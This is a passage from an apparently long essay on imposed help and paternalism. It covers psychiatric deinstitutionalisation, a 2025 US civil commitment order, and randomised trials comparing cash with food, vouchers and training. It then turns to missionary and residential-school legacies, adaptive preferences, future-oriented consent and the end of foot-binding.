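In the United States, court rulings made it harder to hold people in institutions. Kenneth Donaldson spent nearly 15 years in a Florida mental hospital, repeatedly asking to leave. In his case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state can't confine someone who isn't dangerous and can live safely outside, unless it offers something more than custody. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without good reason is discrimination. The two women in that case had stayed in a Georgia hospital long after their doctors thought they could live in the community.

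People who moved out of institutions with proper support mostly did well. In 1978 a federal judge ordered Pennsylvania to move the 1,154 residents of Pennhurst, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, into small homes. James Conroy and Valerie Bradley's *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (1985) compared people who had moved with similar people still waiting to move, and found that those who had moved gained more everyday skills. Most families had opposed the move, but afterwards most approved of it.

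Julian Leff and Noam Trieman followed more than 600 long-stay patients for five years after they left two London psychiatric hospitals that were closing. The patients' symptoms changed little, but they made more friends, and most wanted to stay in their new homes. Very few became homeless. The study left out people with dementia, and the patients whom staff found hardest to place went to other specialist units, so its results apply to the easier cases.

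Some evidence favors institutions. David Strauss and Theodore Kastner reported in 1996 that people with intellectual disabilities in California who lived in the community were 72 percent more likely to die than those in institutions, after adjusting for how disabled they were. Critics disputed the adjustment, and a study of people who had left Pennhurst found no such increase. Still, small homes have to find another way to provide the nursing care that a large institution has on site.

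In London, the money for each patient's care moved with him from the hospital to local services. American states mostly didn't do this. Their mental hospitals held about 559,000 people in 1955 and about 130,000 by 1980. A 1963 law was supposed to pay for some 1,500 community mental health centres, but only about half opened. From 1965 the federal Medicaid programme paid for nursing homes but not for most adults in mental hospitals, so a state could save money by discharging a patient whether or not anyone was ready to look after him. Many old people went from one institution to another, and some younger patients ended up on the street or in jail.

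In 2015 the health department of Gauteng province in South Africa ended its contract with Life Esidimeni, a company that cared for psychiatric patients, and moved well over a thousand people out. Officials said they were saving money and following a national policy of community care. They sent many of the patients to charities without valid licences, some of which couldn't feed them or keep them warm. At least 144 people died. Most of the patients and their families had no say in the move, and relatives who went to court to stop it failed. Officials used the language of the people who had campaigned to close institutions, but they still imposed care on their own terms.

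### The return of civil commitment

On July 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that favours *civil commitment*, in which a court confines someone for treatment without a criminal conviction. The order, *Executive Order 14321* (2025), says that 274,224 people were living on the streets on a single night the year before, the highest number on record, and that the overwhelming majority had an addiction, a mental illness or both. It proposes moving homeless people into "long-term institutional settings for humane treatment", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *The Civil Commitment Executive Order*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to End Crime and Disorder* (2025) says the Attorney General is to seek to reverse court precedents and end consent decrees that limit commitment, the same general kind of decree that emptied Willowbrook.

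NAMI (2025), a charity for people with mental illness and their families, agreed that homelessness was an urgent crisis but had grave concerns about institutionalization. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, condemned the executive order outright. In *Impact of Civil Commitment Executive Order on the HCH Community*, the National Health Care for the Homeless Council called the order vaguely worded and said that parts of it appeared to conflict with federal law.

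The order can't commit anyone, because state laws and courts decide who may be confined, within limits set by the Supreme Court. Its first effects came through federal funding and the example it set for states. In November 2025 the federal housing department tried to limit permanent housing to 30 percent of its main homelessness grants. States and charities sued, and a judge blocked the change the next month. Meanwhile, Utah planned a 1,300-bed campus in Salt Lake City, where some residents would be under court order.

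Supporters of the order can fairly argue that leaving a psychotic man to freeze in a doorway does little to support his self-determination. But he needs somewhere to go, and a shortage of such places also defeated the reformers of 1963. State psychiatric hospitals had about 36,000 beds in 2023, and patients sent by the criminal courts filled more than half of them.

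## Do people do better when they choose the form of help themselves?

It is hard to say how much tribes gained from running their own services, but aid is easier to test. Over roughly the past twenty years, researchers have randomly given some poor households money and others food, vouchers or training, and compared how they fared. People given money can decide what they need, so these trials are about the closest we have to an experiment on letting recipients choose their own help.

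### Why cash should be worth at least as much

An *in-kind transfer* is aid given as goods or services that the donor has chosen, such as food or housing. A *cash transfer* is aid given as money. Someone who gets $100 in cash can buy $100 worth of food or something else they prefer. Economists therefore expect recipients to value cash at least as highly as goods of equal cost.

The argument assumes that recipients can buy the same goods nearby at the price the donor paid. Cash is strictly better only if they can't easily resell what they are given, because goods that people can freely resell are effectively the same as cash (Currie and Gahvari 2008, *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*).

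Suppose two households, Ana's and Ben's, each have 100 to spend, and a charity gives each food worth 100 that they can't resell. Ana's household would spend 40 percent of any budget on food, and Ben's would spend 20 percent. (Economists call these fixed-share preferences Cobb-Douglas.) If the charity had given cash instead, each household would have had 200 to spend, and Ana's would have bought 80 of food and Ben's 40. The gift leaves each with 100 of food and 100 for everything else, which is 20 more food than Ana's household wanted and 60 more than Ben's.

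We can calculate what the food is worth to Ben's household by scoring any combination of food (F) and other goods (X) as F^0.2 × X^0.8, the Cobb-Douglas formula for someone who spends 20 percent of their budget on food. With the gift, the household has 100 of each, which scores 100^0.2 × 100^0.8 = 100. If it could spend a budget of M freely, it would buy 0.2M of food and 0.8M of other goods, which scores about 0.606M. It would need a budget of 100 / 0.606 = 165 to match the score it gets with the gift. It already has 100, so the food is worth about 65 in cash. For Ana's household, the multiplier is 0.510, the budget it needs is 196, and the food is worth about 96.

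| Share of budget spent on food | Food bought if the gift is cash | Food eaten if the gift is food | What the food is worth in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 40% (Ana) | 80 | 100 | 96 |
| 20% (Ben) | 40 | 100 | 65 |

The household in the top row wants more food than the charity brings, so it buys another 20 and ends up with exactly what it would have had if given cash. Economists call a gift like this *infra-marginal*. Very poor people spend so much on food that a modest food parcel is often infra-marginal for them, in which case food and cash should, in theory, have the same effect.

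If Ben's household could resell food at half the shop price, it would sell 40 of it, and the gift would be worth about 72 instead of 65. Resale recovers some of the value that recipients lose when donors choose for them, though donors tend to regard it as abuse.

### The case for giving goods

Governments mostly don't follow this advice. Currie and Gahvari calculate that about 93 percent of US spending on children through the main public programmes in 2002 was in kind, much of it on schooling. They review the reasons economists have given for this, some of which are good.

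One reason is local prices. If a village is far from any market and everyone in it suddenly has more money, traders may simply charge more, whereas a truckload of food pushes prices down. This can matter a great deal in a famine. It can also matter to people who get no aid. Deon Filmer and colleagues studied a cash programme in the Philippines in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (2023). They found that it raised the price of fresh protein-rich foods, and that stunting rose by 11 percentage points among young children whose families didn't qualify. (Cheap food has losers as well, since it hurts the farmers who sell it.)

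Giving goods instead of cash can also help aid reach the people it is meant for. If an office offers cash to anyone who claims to be poor, people who aren't poor have a reason to claim it too. Fewer of them will queue for plain rice or move into a cramped flat. A donor can offer rice for this reason without having any opinion about what poor people should eat, but the method works by making the help worse, including for the poor.

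The argument from children is harder to answer, and even Mill made an exception for them. Parents receive the money, and some may not spend it as their children would wish. Currie and Gahvari cite evidence that an American programme providing specific foods to pregnant women and infants improved infants' health, and that school breakfasts raised test scores. Much larger cash welfare payments had no effect on birth weight.

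The last reason for giving help in kind is that many taxpayers want poor people to be fed and housed, and don't much care about their general satisfaction. In Currie and Gahvari's example, a poor household has 100 of its own and receives 125. If the 125 comes as a particular good, the household consumes 125 of that good and 100 of everything else. If it comes as cash, the household splits the total evenly and consumes 112.5 of each. Giving in kind therefore makes the household consume 12.5 more of the good for the same money, which is better for a taxpayer who cares only about that good.

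Currie and Gahvari conclude that paternalism and donors' preferences are the leading explanations for in-kind aid. Recipients may still gain from accepting aid in the form donors prefer. If taxpayers would give 100 in food but only 60 in cash, Ben's household is better off with the food, which is worth 65 in cash to them.

### Food or money in Mexico

Mexico ran a good test of the theory in the mid-2000s, when its government was starting to send boxes of food to poor villages. Each box held ten foods, including beans, rice, oil and powdered milk, that nutritionists had picked to improve people's diets. The government randomly assigned about 200 villages to receive the food, cash or nothing. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) compared the three groups.

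The cash was 150 pesos a month, about $15, which is what the government paid wholesale for a box of food. The same food would have cost about 205 pesos in village shops. After adjusting for this gap, Cunha couldn't detect any difference between food and cash in how much total food consumption rose. The theory predicts this, because these households already spent about 60 percent of their budgets on food.

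The box did change which foods people ate. It contained a lot of powdered milk, which about 82 percent of the households that got cash didn't consume at all. Households that got the box consumed much more powdered milk, but cut back on liquid milk by about half that increase. The box led people to consume about 57 pesos more of its ten foods than the cash did, or 28 percent of the box's value. Households that got cash seem to have bought more fruit and vegetables, which the box didn't contain.

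Neither kind of aid measurably increased spending on alcohol or tobacco. Most of the people surveyed were women, who may not have known how much their husbands drank. But the households' other purchases added up to more than the whole transfer, which left little money for alcohol.

The best argument for the box is its effect on children's nutrition. Its milk and corn flour contained added iron and zinc. The share of young children who got the recommended amount of iron rose by 11 percentage points more with food than with cash, and the difference for zinc was 9 points. Part of that gap may be because the box was worth more than the cash. Cunha found no meaningful difference in the children's height, weight, sickness or anaemia after about a year of aid. Delivering the food cost at least 18 percent more than delivering the cash.

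He also reports that the boxes lowered the prices of the foods in them by 3 to 4 percent, while cash didn't raise prices. So the argument from local prices was right about the direction of the effect in Mexico, but the effect was small.

### Vouchers in Ecuador and Indonesia

A *voucher* gives recipients some choice, but only among things the donor approves of. In 2011 the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, tried vouchers alongside food and cash in northern Ecuador, where it was helping Colombian refugees and their poor neighbours. *Cash, food, or vouchers* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial. Recipients got six monthly transfers worth $40 each. Some neighbourhoods got rice, oil, lentils and tinned sardines, some got money on a bank card, and some got vouchers for a list of nutritious foods at a supermarket. A control group got nothing. Everyone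 who received aid had to attend nutrition classes.

The three kinds of aid raised the value of the food people ate by 14 to 20 percent, and the differences between them were too small to be statistically reliable. The effects on diet differed more:

| | Food | Cash | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in calories per person | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Increase in a score for the variety and quality of the diet | 12% | 11% | 16% |
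| Delivery cost of raising calories by 15% | $8.19 | $3.74 | $2.73 |

Which of these did best depends on what the donor wanted. Food raised calories the most, but it also raised them by 15 percent in households that were already eating enough, and it isn't obvious that this did them any good. Vouchers did the most for variety, which the World Food Programme was trying to promote. Cash did worst on most of these measures, but they all concern food and don't count savings. People who got cash told researchers they had spent about 83 percent of their latest payment on food, saved some of it and used a little for other things.

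*Electronic Food Vouchers* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment in Indonesia, where the government replaced deliveries of subsidized rice with electronic vouchers. It introduced them in random order across 105 districts with 3.4 million eligible households. Under the old system, local leaders had often shared the rice among many more families than the government intended, so the poorest got only part of their ration. With vouchers, the intended households received 46 percent more aid, and poverty among the poorest 15 percent of households fell by about a fifth.

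Recipients could spend these vouchers only on rice and eggs, so the government still largely controlled what they bought. They could pick better rice, and some did. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023), in *Cash versus Kind*, attribute the gains to more of the aid reaching the right households, as well as to better food. So the vouchers may have helped more by bypassing a middleman than by giving recipients a choice. The middleman may have had his own reasons for sharing the rice, though, and families who no longer got any might well have preferred the old system.

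### A whole programme against the same money

Food parcels are easy to compare with cash, but much aid is more like the civilizing mission's offer of training and advice, and is expensive to run. McIntosh and Zeitlin tested one such programme in Rwanda, Gikuriro ("well-growing child"), which taught mothers about nutrition and hygiene, ran farming schools that handed out seed and small livestock, and set up savings groups. They randomly assigned 248 villages to receive Gikuriro, cash from the charity GiveDirectly, or nothing for the time being. Poor households were eligible if they included a pregnant woman or a child under five.

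Such a comparison is hard to make fair, because nobody knows what a programme will cost per household until it is over. The researchers got round this by varying the size of the cash grants at random. Once they knew what Gikuriro had cost, they could estimate what a cash grant costing exactly the same would have done.

Gikuriro cost about $124 per household. After thirteen months its households had saved more, which was one of its aims, but their diets were no more varied and their children had grown no better. Cash grants that cost the same didn't improve children's growth either, but they let families consume more, pay off debts and buy assets. A much larger grant, costing $517, improved diets, reduced child deaths, and made children slightly taller and heavier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

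This is a fairly bad result for Gikuriro, but thirteen months is a short time to change how children grow, and Gikuriro's services arrived partway through. A similar programme in Burundi, which also gave out food, reduced anaemia among new mothers. Nobody tested a $517 version of Gikuriro, so we can't tell whether the large grant did well because it was cash or because it was large.

A family that took part in all of Gikuriro would have received training and goods worth about $70, including about $5 in goods it could keep. The rest was teaching, which would not have helped much if the family already knew what its children should eat but couldn't afford it.

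### Large grants in Kenya

The best results for cash come from Kenya, where GiveDirectly has sent unusually large sums to poor rural households by mobile phone. In the trial reported in Haushofer and Shapiro's *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor*, the smaller of two grants was $404 after adjusting for local prices, at least twice what an average household in the area consumed in a month. GiveDirectly told recipients they could spend the money on anything. The trial covered 1,440 households in 120 villages, according to J-PAL's *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*.

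Recipients' monthly consumption averaged $193 about nine months after the payments began, compared with $158 for households that got nothing. Recipients were also happier and less stressed. In their replication, *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers*, Wang and Luo (2019) also report gains in assets, income and food security, but no overall effect on health, education or women's power within the household.

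If a whole district receives money, prices may rise and cancel the benefit. Dennis Egger and colleagues tested this in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households in 653 villages in western Kenya. At their peak, the transfers equalled about 15 percent of the local economy. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Recipients spent the money at local businesses, and neighbours who received nothing also consumed more. The researchers estimate that each dollar raised local income by about $2.50.

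In 2025 several of the same researchers studied whether the money had kept children alive. Michael Walker and colleagues collected records of more than 100,000 births for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* and found that infant deaths had fallen by 48 percent and deaths before age five by 45 percent. The money helped most when it came around the time of a birth. Women who got it then were more likely to give birth in a hospital and did much less heavy work late in pregnancy.

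Nobody had told these families to spend the money on having babies safely. But the benefit was greatest for people who lived near a clinic with a doctor, and death rates went back up after the transfers stopped. A family can use $1,000 to get to a hospital only if there is one to go to, so the result doesn't support closing clinics and handing out money instead.

### Disappointing results in the United States

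American trials have been much less encouraging. Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 low-income mothers soon after they gave birth and assigned them at random to receive either $333 or $20 a month. Early results, which got a lot of attention, suggested that the larger payments had changed the children's brain activity by the age of one. But Kimberly Noble and colleagues reported in 2025 that at the age of four there was no clear difference between the two groups of children in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity.

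OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The people who got $1,000 spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to others. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this faded in the second. Their physical health didn't measurably change. They worked a little over an hour a week less than the people who got $50.

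This is probably largely because Americans are richer, so an extra $333 matters less to them. Egger's Kenyan households received about three-quarters of a year's spending. The pandemic also interfered with Baby's First Years, because government payments in 2020 and 2021 gave the mothers in both groups far more than usual.

But the results may also look worse than they are because people who choose for themselves choose different things. One mother fixes her car, another moves to a better flat and a third repays her sister. Each may have been right about what she needed, but no single outcome changes much across the group. A nutrition programme, by contrast, spends all its money on one thing, so researchers know in advance what to measure.

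When recipients worked fewer hours, many people took it as a sign that the money had done harm. Taxpayers may have good reason to object to paying for someone else's time off, but a tired warehouse worker who gives up part of a shift to be with her children has used the money for something she wanted. Hours worked are mostly evidence of whether the donor got what he paid for, which is a different question from whether she is better off.

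Still, the American results count against the more enthusiastic claims for cash. At these amounts, money alone apparently doesn't improve poor children's development by the age of four, though some people had hoped it would.

### People who would rather have the food

Many people prefer food to cash, which they would not do if cash were always at least as good. In 2011 the economist Reetika Khera and her colleagues visited nine Indian states and surveyed about 1,200 poor households that could buy cheap grain from government ration shops. In *Cash vs. In-Kind Transfers* (2014), she reports that about two-thirds preferred the grain to cash of equal value, and fewer than a fifth preferred cash.

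Their reasons were mostly practical. The bank and the market were far away. Prices might rise without the government raising the payment to match, so 100 rupees would buy less, a risk they avoided with a sack of rice. Some people worried that the household would waste the money or that the men would control it, while grain in the house would get eaten. These objections show that the theory's assumptions fail in many villages, more than they refute the theory itself.

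The answers also varied with how well the ration shops worked. In Andhra Pradesh and Chhattisgarh, where people generally got their full ration, about nine in ten wanted to keep it. In Bihar, where much of the grain disappeared on the way, more than half would have preferred cash. People seem to have judged fairly accurately which kind of help was likely to reach them, rather than just preferring what they were used to.

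Kalle Hirvonen and John Hoddinott, whom McIntosh and Zeitlin cite, found the same pattern in Ethiopia. Poor and remote households may prefer food to cash because there is little to buy locally when harvests are bad. People nearer to markets were more likely to want cash, and rising food prices made people favour food.

A donor who gives everyone cash because economists have shown that recipients prefer it may still be imposing his own idea of what they want. He would do better to ask them, and to ask again when prices change.

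### How much the recipients really chose

None of these trials let people choose between money and goods, because researchers assigned one or the other at random. In Rwanda some recipients could choose how they received their cash, but they couldn't swap it for Gikuriro. Donors also decided how much to give and which households were poor enough to get it. Cash gives people control over how they spend the money but very little else, so recipients gain much less power than a tribe does when it takes over its own clinic.

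Within those limits, the trials are evidence against the fear that poor people will waste money if nobody supervises them. The Mexican and Kenyan recipients mostly spent it sensibly by ordinary standards. But recipients didn't always do better when they made the choice themselves. Food increased calorie intake more than cash did in Ecuador, and iron intake more in Mexico. A donor with one narrow aim and good information can sometimes get more of what he wants by choosing for people.

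*Cash or Condition?* (2011), by Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler, reports on a trial in Malawi that gave money to teenage girls and young women and their families. Some received it only if the girl attended school regularly, and others received it whatever she did. The conditional money reduced dropping out more than twice as much as the unconditional money. But girls in the unconditional group were less likely to marry or become pregnant than those in the conditional group, and the difference came entirely from girls who had left school. In the conditional group, these girls lost their payments when they may have needed them most.

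This resembles the American ration law of 1893 but is milder. The money in Malawi was extra, so families who missed out were no worse off than before the trial, whereas the ration law took away food that people already depended on.

None of these experiments tests anything like the 1893 law, and no ethics board would approve one that did. Most of the recipients were adults in charge of their own households, and they could turn the aid down without penalty. In 2015 about 45 percent of eligible households in Homa Bay, in western Kenya, refused GiveDirectly's money, many because of rumours linking it to devil worship. They were making an expensive mistake by the donor's standards, and probably by their own if they had known more. GiveDirectly tried to reassure them, but it didn't take anything away from those who still refused.

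## Can imposed help turn out to be right by the recipients' own standards?

If the families in Homa Bay were wrong to turn down GiveDirectly's money, a benefactor who overrules people will sometimes be right. Centuries of missions and schools probably also left behind some things that recipients valued. Economists have found some lasting benefits in census records and surveys.

### Missions and later prosperity

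From 1609 the Jesuits, a Catholic order known for its teaching, founded 30 missions among the Guarani people of what is now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. They taught children to read, write and do sums, and trained adults in crafts such as masonry and embroidery. Spain expelled the order in 1767, and the priests never came back.

Valencia Caicedo (2017), in *The Mission*, compared 578 present-day municipalities by their distance from the nearest Jesuit mission, adjusting for factors including altitude and climate. In Brazil, people 100 kilometres closer to a mission had about two-thirds of a year more schooling, against an average of five years. Incomes near the old missions were about 10 percent higher. The journal version, Valencia Caicedo (2019), reports a schooling gap of 10 to 15 percent.

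Valencia Caicedo tested whether the Jesuits had simply picked good places by looking at missions they had abandoned by 1659, mainly because Portuguese slave hunters kept raiding them. He found no benefit near those missions, or near Franciscan missions to the Guarani, which put less emphasis on schooling. These checks make this explanation less likely, but places that slave hunters could easily reach may have differed in other ways, and the Franciscans had arrived first and settled closer to existing towns.

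Even if the effect is real, it is an awkward defence of imposed help. The Guarani had a strong reason to join the missions, which offered protection from slave hunters. Families lived together, and the priests taught in Guarani. In Paraguay, people who live near the old missions are more likely than others to say they learned folktales and traditional medicine from their parents. The missions also had terrible epidemics, and their population fell by about half in the 1730s. Comparing modern towns doesn't account for those deaths.

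*The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (Woodberry, 2012) argues that Protestant missionaries who sought converts were a crucial catalyst for stable democracy around the world. *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy* (Elena Nikolova and Jakub Polansky, 2020) repeats the statistical analysis with 26 other measures of democracy and a longer period, and reports that the relationship disappears. Some missionaries, such as John Philip, did campaign for legal rights, but the worldwide link between missionaries and democracy now looks doubtful.

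Most studies of this kind also have trouble accounting for where missionaries went. *The Economics of Missionary Expansion* (Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi, 2022) traces missions in Ghana year by year from 1751 to 1932 and uses less detailed data for 43 African countries. Missionaries started in healthier, richer and more accessible places, so a district with an old mission may be better off today because it was better off to begin with.

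The people who moved to missions may have been unusual too. *When selection trumps persistence*, which uses an 1849 census of mission stations at the Cape, points out that studies of lasting effects usually ignore this possibility. A Khoikhoi family that managed to leave a white farmer's land and move to a station may already have been determined to educate its children.

### Gains and losses from residential schools

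The evidence on residential schools is more uncomfortable because some of the better studies find gains, although a simple comparison does not. In a 1991 survey of Indigenous people in western Canada, 39 percent of former pupils had jobs, compared with 49 percent of people who hadn't attended. But officials had chosen which children to send, often from families they considered neglectful or too traditional, so the comparison mixes the effect of the schools with the effect of that choice.

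Feir (2016), in *The long-term effects of forcible assimilation policy*, found a way to separate the two. When the government began closing the schools after 1945, the Catholic Church resisted hardest where it had few other institutions. Attendance therefore fell faster in some places than in others, for reasons that Feir argues had little to do with the children. Feir's 2013 working paper uses these differences to estimate what attending did to people:

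| Outcome in adulthood | Effect of attending, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Finished high school, among those who reached it | +17 |
| Had a job | +15 |
| Received government payments | −16 |
| Lived outside an Indigenous community | +16 |
| Took part in traditional activities | −10 |
| Spoke an Indigenous language at home | −8 |

About 20 percent of former pupils spoke an Indigenous language at home, and an estimated 28 percent would have if they had never attended. Former pupils of the schools with the highest rates of abuse claims showed no economic gains, though only about 70 people in the data had attended one of these schools.

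American results conflict. Gregg (2018), in *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools*, found that reservations that had sent more children to distant boarding schools between 1911 and 1932 now have higher incomes and graduation rates, and more people who speak only English. Maruthiah (2024), in *Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations*, instead compared individuals who were young enough to be sent away when a school began recruiting on their reservation with those who were already too old. By 1910 the younger group had gained few economic benefits, though they were more likely to speak English and marry white Americans. Their children were less likely to marry white Americans, which is nearly the opposite of what the schools were meant to achieve.

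Auld and Feir (2019), in *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930*, estimate that attending a Canadian residential school made people half an inch to an inch taller and less likely to have diabetes. But former pupils were less likely to say that their health was good. The gains were mainly among people born after about 1960. By then, the government had tightened health rules and was sending some children to the schools for medical care they couldn't get at home. Auld and Feir conclude that improving care outside the schools sooner would also have helped.

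Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan examined records of more than 1,760 children who entered residential schools between 1919 and the 1950s, and found that most arrived at a healthy weight. We therefore shouldn't assume that the schools rescued earlier pupils from hunger.

Feir (2015), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education*, found that children whose mothers had attended residential schools were healthier but did worse at school. *Institutional Trust and the Intergenerational Transmission of Human Capital* suggests that they may have done worse because the residential schools led families to distrust education.

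### What the averages can't tell us

Feir's survey left out people in prison, people without homes, and anyone who had died before 1991. Its oldest respondents were born in 1926, so it misses most of the years when pupils were dying in the largest numbers.

If a school takes 100 children, five of whom die, and the other 95 grow up to earn 15 percent more than they otherwise would have, a survey of the survivors would find a gain of 15 percent. Even if we count the earnings of the dead as zero, the average gain is still about 9 percent (0.95 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09), which no parent would accept as a description of what happened.

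Even for the survivors, there is no agreed way to weigh the loss of a language against the gain of a job. Some families would have accepted that trade and others would have refused it, and an average effect doesn't show how many of each there were. In 1944 Sofia Medina of Zia Pueblo in New Mexico, aged 12 and knowing two words of English, went to a Catholic boarding school that charged $50 a year. Her family could barely afford it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Indian Boarding Schools, Then and Now*. The nuns didn't punish girls for speaking their own language. Her family's sacrifice is good evidence that they wanted schooling, but Zia had no public school, so it is weaker evidence that they wanted her to live away from home.

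Residential schools should be compared with the same schooling without removal or coercion, which is roughly what First Nations had asked for in the treaty talks. Feir's study compares them with what the government actually provided, which was often a poor day school and no high school within reach. If a government provides only one way to get a high school diploma, people who go through it will get more diplomas, but that doesn't show that the government had to take children from their parents.

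But Feir has evidence that points the other way. Among younger respondents who had lived away from home while at school, those at residential schools were not much more likely to graduate than those who had boarded elsewhere, mostly among white people. The residential school students were more likely to have kept their language. Feir infers that leaving home caused most of both the gains and the losses. If so, families may have faced a trade-off between schooling and culture.

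But children who boarded in town also lived near a high school, while some who stayed at home spent up to two hours on a bus each way. Nobody knows how the children would have done with a good school near home. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where boarding schools on the reservations cost about as much per pupil as the distant ones and taught much the same things, and where Maruthiah found that recruitment by the distant schools added little economically. If the trade-off was real, that is a reason to let parents decide, since they would have had to live with both the gains and the losses.

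### Wishes shaped by a lack of options

A benefactor might answer that the parents' refusal shouldn't count for much, because people who have had few choices learn to want very little. This is the problem of *adaptive preferences*, wishes that people might drop if they had more options. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses it in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme began discussions with them about their conditions, they apparently hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished or felt angry. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

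The fact that these women weren't complaining didn't mean they had been fine. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as being able to eat well and get an education, whether or not people currently ask for them. But she generally wants adults to decide for themselves whether to use a capability, so that someone with enough food can still choose to fast.

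Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), thinks outsiders are too quick to assume that deprived people have stopped wanting better lives. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may care a great deal about her own health but depend on the men's goodwill for somewhere to live. She has made a reasonable bargain in a bad situation, and ending it could leave her worse off. When outsiders suspect that a preference is adaptive, Khader wants them to talk with the person and improve her options, and expects them to find that they have sometimes misread her.

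This seems right, and it makes the idea much less useful to a colonial official. One can test whether a wish comes from a lack of options by adding options and seeing whether the wish changes. The government programme in Andhra Pradesh did something like this by giving women information. The 1893 ration law did the reverse by making it harder to refuse school. Parents who gave in to hunger had adapted to the official's threat, so their consent was less trustworthy than their earlier refusal. Hungry villagers who entered California's missions were in a similar position.

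Adding options doesn't always resolve the disagreement between benefactor and recipient. Some people will turn down a good school that is free, close to home and taught in their own language. The benefactor can still think they are wrong, but he can no longer attribute their refusal to a lack of choice.

### Being glad afterwards

Parents often overrule children in the hope that the children will later be grateful. Gerald Dworkin called this hoped-for approval "future-oriented consent". It seems a promising way to judge imposed help by the recipients' own standards, because the recipients themselves eventually decide whether the help was right.

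Imposed help may change the person who later judges it. A school that spends ten years teaching a girl to despise her grandmother's religion can't cite her contempt as proof that the school was right. Even without indoctrination, people grow attached to the lives they have. Elizabeth Harman examines this in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). Parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant might reason that without one their child will grow up deaf and be glad of it. They may well be right, but a child with the implant would probably be glad of that life too. If someone would approve either way, their approval doesn't show which choice was better.

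We can't dismiss every approval the treatment helped produce, however, because nearly all education changes what people value. Someone who has learned to read can judge the value of reading better than she could before. Her approval counts for more if she knows what the alternative was like, if she can criticize the treatment without suffering for it, and if people who escaped the treatment tend to agree with her.

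Psychiatric patients are a useful test because treatment may restore the judgement some of them had before they fell ill. Stefan Priebe and colleagues followed patients whom English hospitals had admitted against their will, and reported in 2009 that about 40 percent of those they interviewed a year later thought the admission had been justified. It is hard to say that so many people had all merely got used to it, but most of those interviewed did not endorse the decision, even after treatment.

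People can also be glad of part of the help imposed on them. Chauncey Yellow Robe, a Lakota from South Dakota, arrived at Carlisle in 1883 speaking no English, graduated in 1894 and married a white American. He was a success by Pratt's standards, but he also taught his daughters about Lakota language and customs and joined the Society of American Indians, founded in 1911 to campaign for Native Americans' rights. Maruthiah notes that at least 10 of the 18 people on the society's first committee had attended distant boarding schools. Someone like Yellow Robe could make good use of English without agreeing that he should have had to give up Lakota to learn it.

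### How foot-binding ended

For centuries, many Chinese mothers bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones bent or broke. They were mostly trying to help, because a girl with natural feet might not find a good husband. Many daughters later approved of this painful help that had been imposed on them. They took pride in their small feet and bound their own daughters' feet.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explains why footbinding lasted even among parents who hated it. As long as other families wanted brides with bound feet, a family that stopped alone would damage its daughter's marriage prospects, so parents needed a way to stop together. An imperial ban in the 1660s failed.

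In the 1870s a missionary in Xiamen, John Macgowan, helped start a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet. Members of later societies also promised that their sons would not marry women with bound feet, so that girls with natural feet would have husbands. Chinese reformers such as Kang Youwei organized societies in the 1890s, and Alicia Little, an English writer, started one in 1895 that aimed to persuade influential families. Campaigners also told people that women elsewhere managed well with natural feet. In Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, about 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of the girls born after 1919 did.

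This is about as good as outside intervention gets. The foreigners brought information and a method, but Chinese families decided whether to make the promise. It also served something they already wanted, which was for their daughters to marry well.

After the new republic banned foot-binding in 1912, some local governments sent inspectors to fine women and make them unbind, which could be painful and humiliating for adults whose feet had already set. The historian Dorothy Ko describes these women's experience in *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005). Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), doubt that campaigns were the main reason foot-binding declined. They argue that binding kept girls sitting still at jobs such as spinning cotton, and that it faded when factory-made cloth made this work less valuable. Changes in work probably made the promise easier to keep, but they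 explain less well why families needed societies to make it.

Stopping a parent from breaking a four-year-old's bones is much easier to justify than making a sixty-year-old take off her bandages. The girl is too young to decide for herself and the damage is permanent, whereas the older woman can decide, and unbinding her feet may do her little good.

### Overruling people with safeguards

Almost everyone accepts some overruling. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, you may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient for a similar reason. In both cases the helper guesses what the person wants, and the guess is very safe. The helper also doesn't have to rely on it for long, because someone can soon tell the man about the bridge,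 and the patient may wake up and refuse further treatment.

The longer people are overruled, the less safe it is to guess that they would approve, and the law usually requires more safeguards. In England, a single doctor's recommendation can support holding someone in a psychiatric hospital for up to 72 hours in an emergency. Keeping them longer requires a second doctor, and the patient can then ask an independent tribunal for release. The tribunal matters because sincere doctors may still be wrong and are badly placed to notice it themselves.

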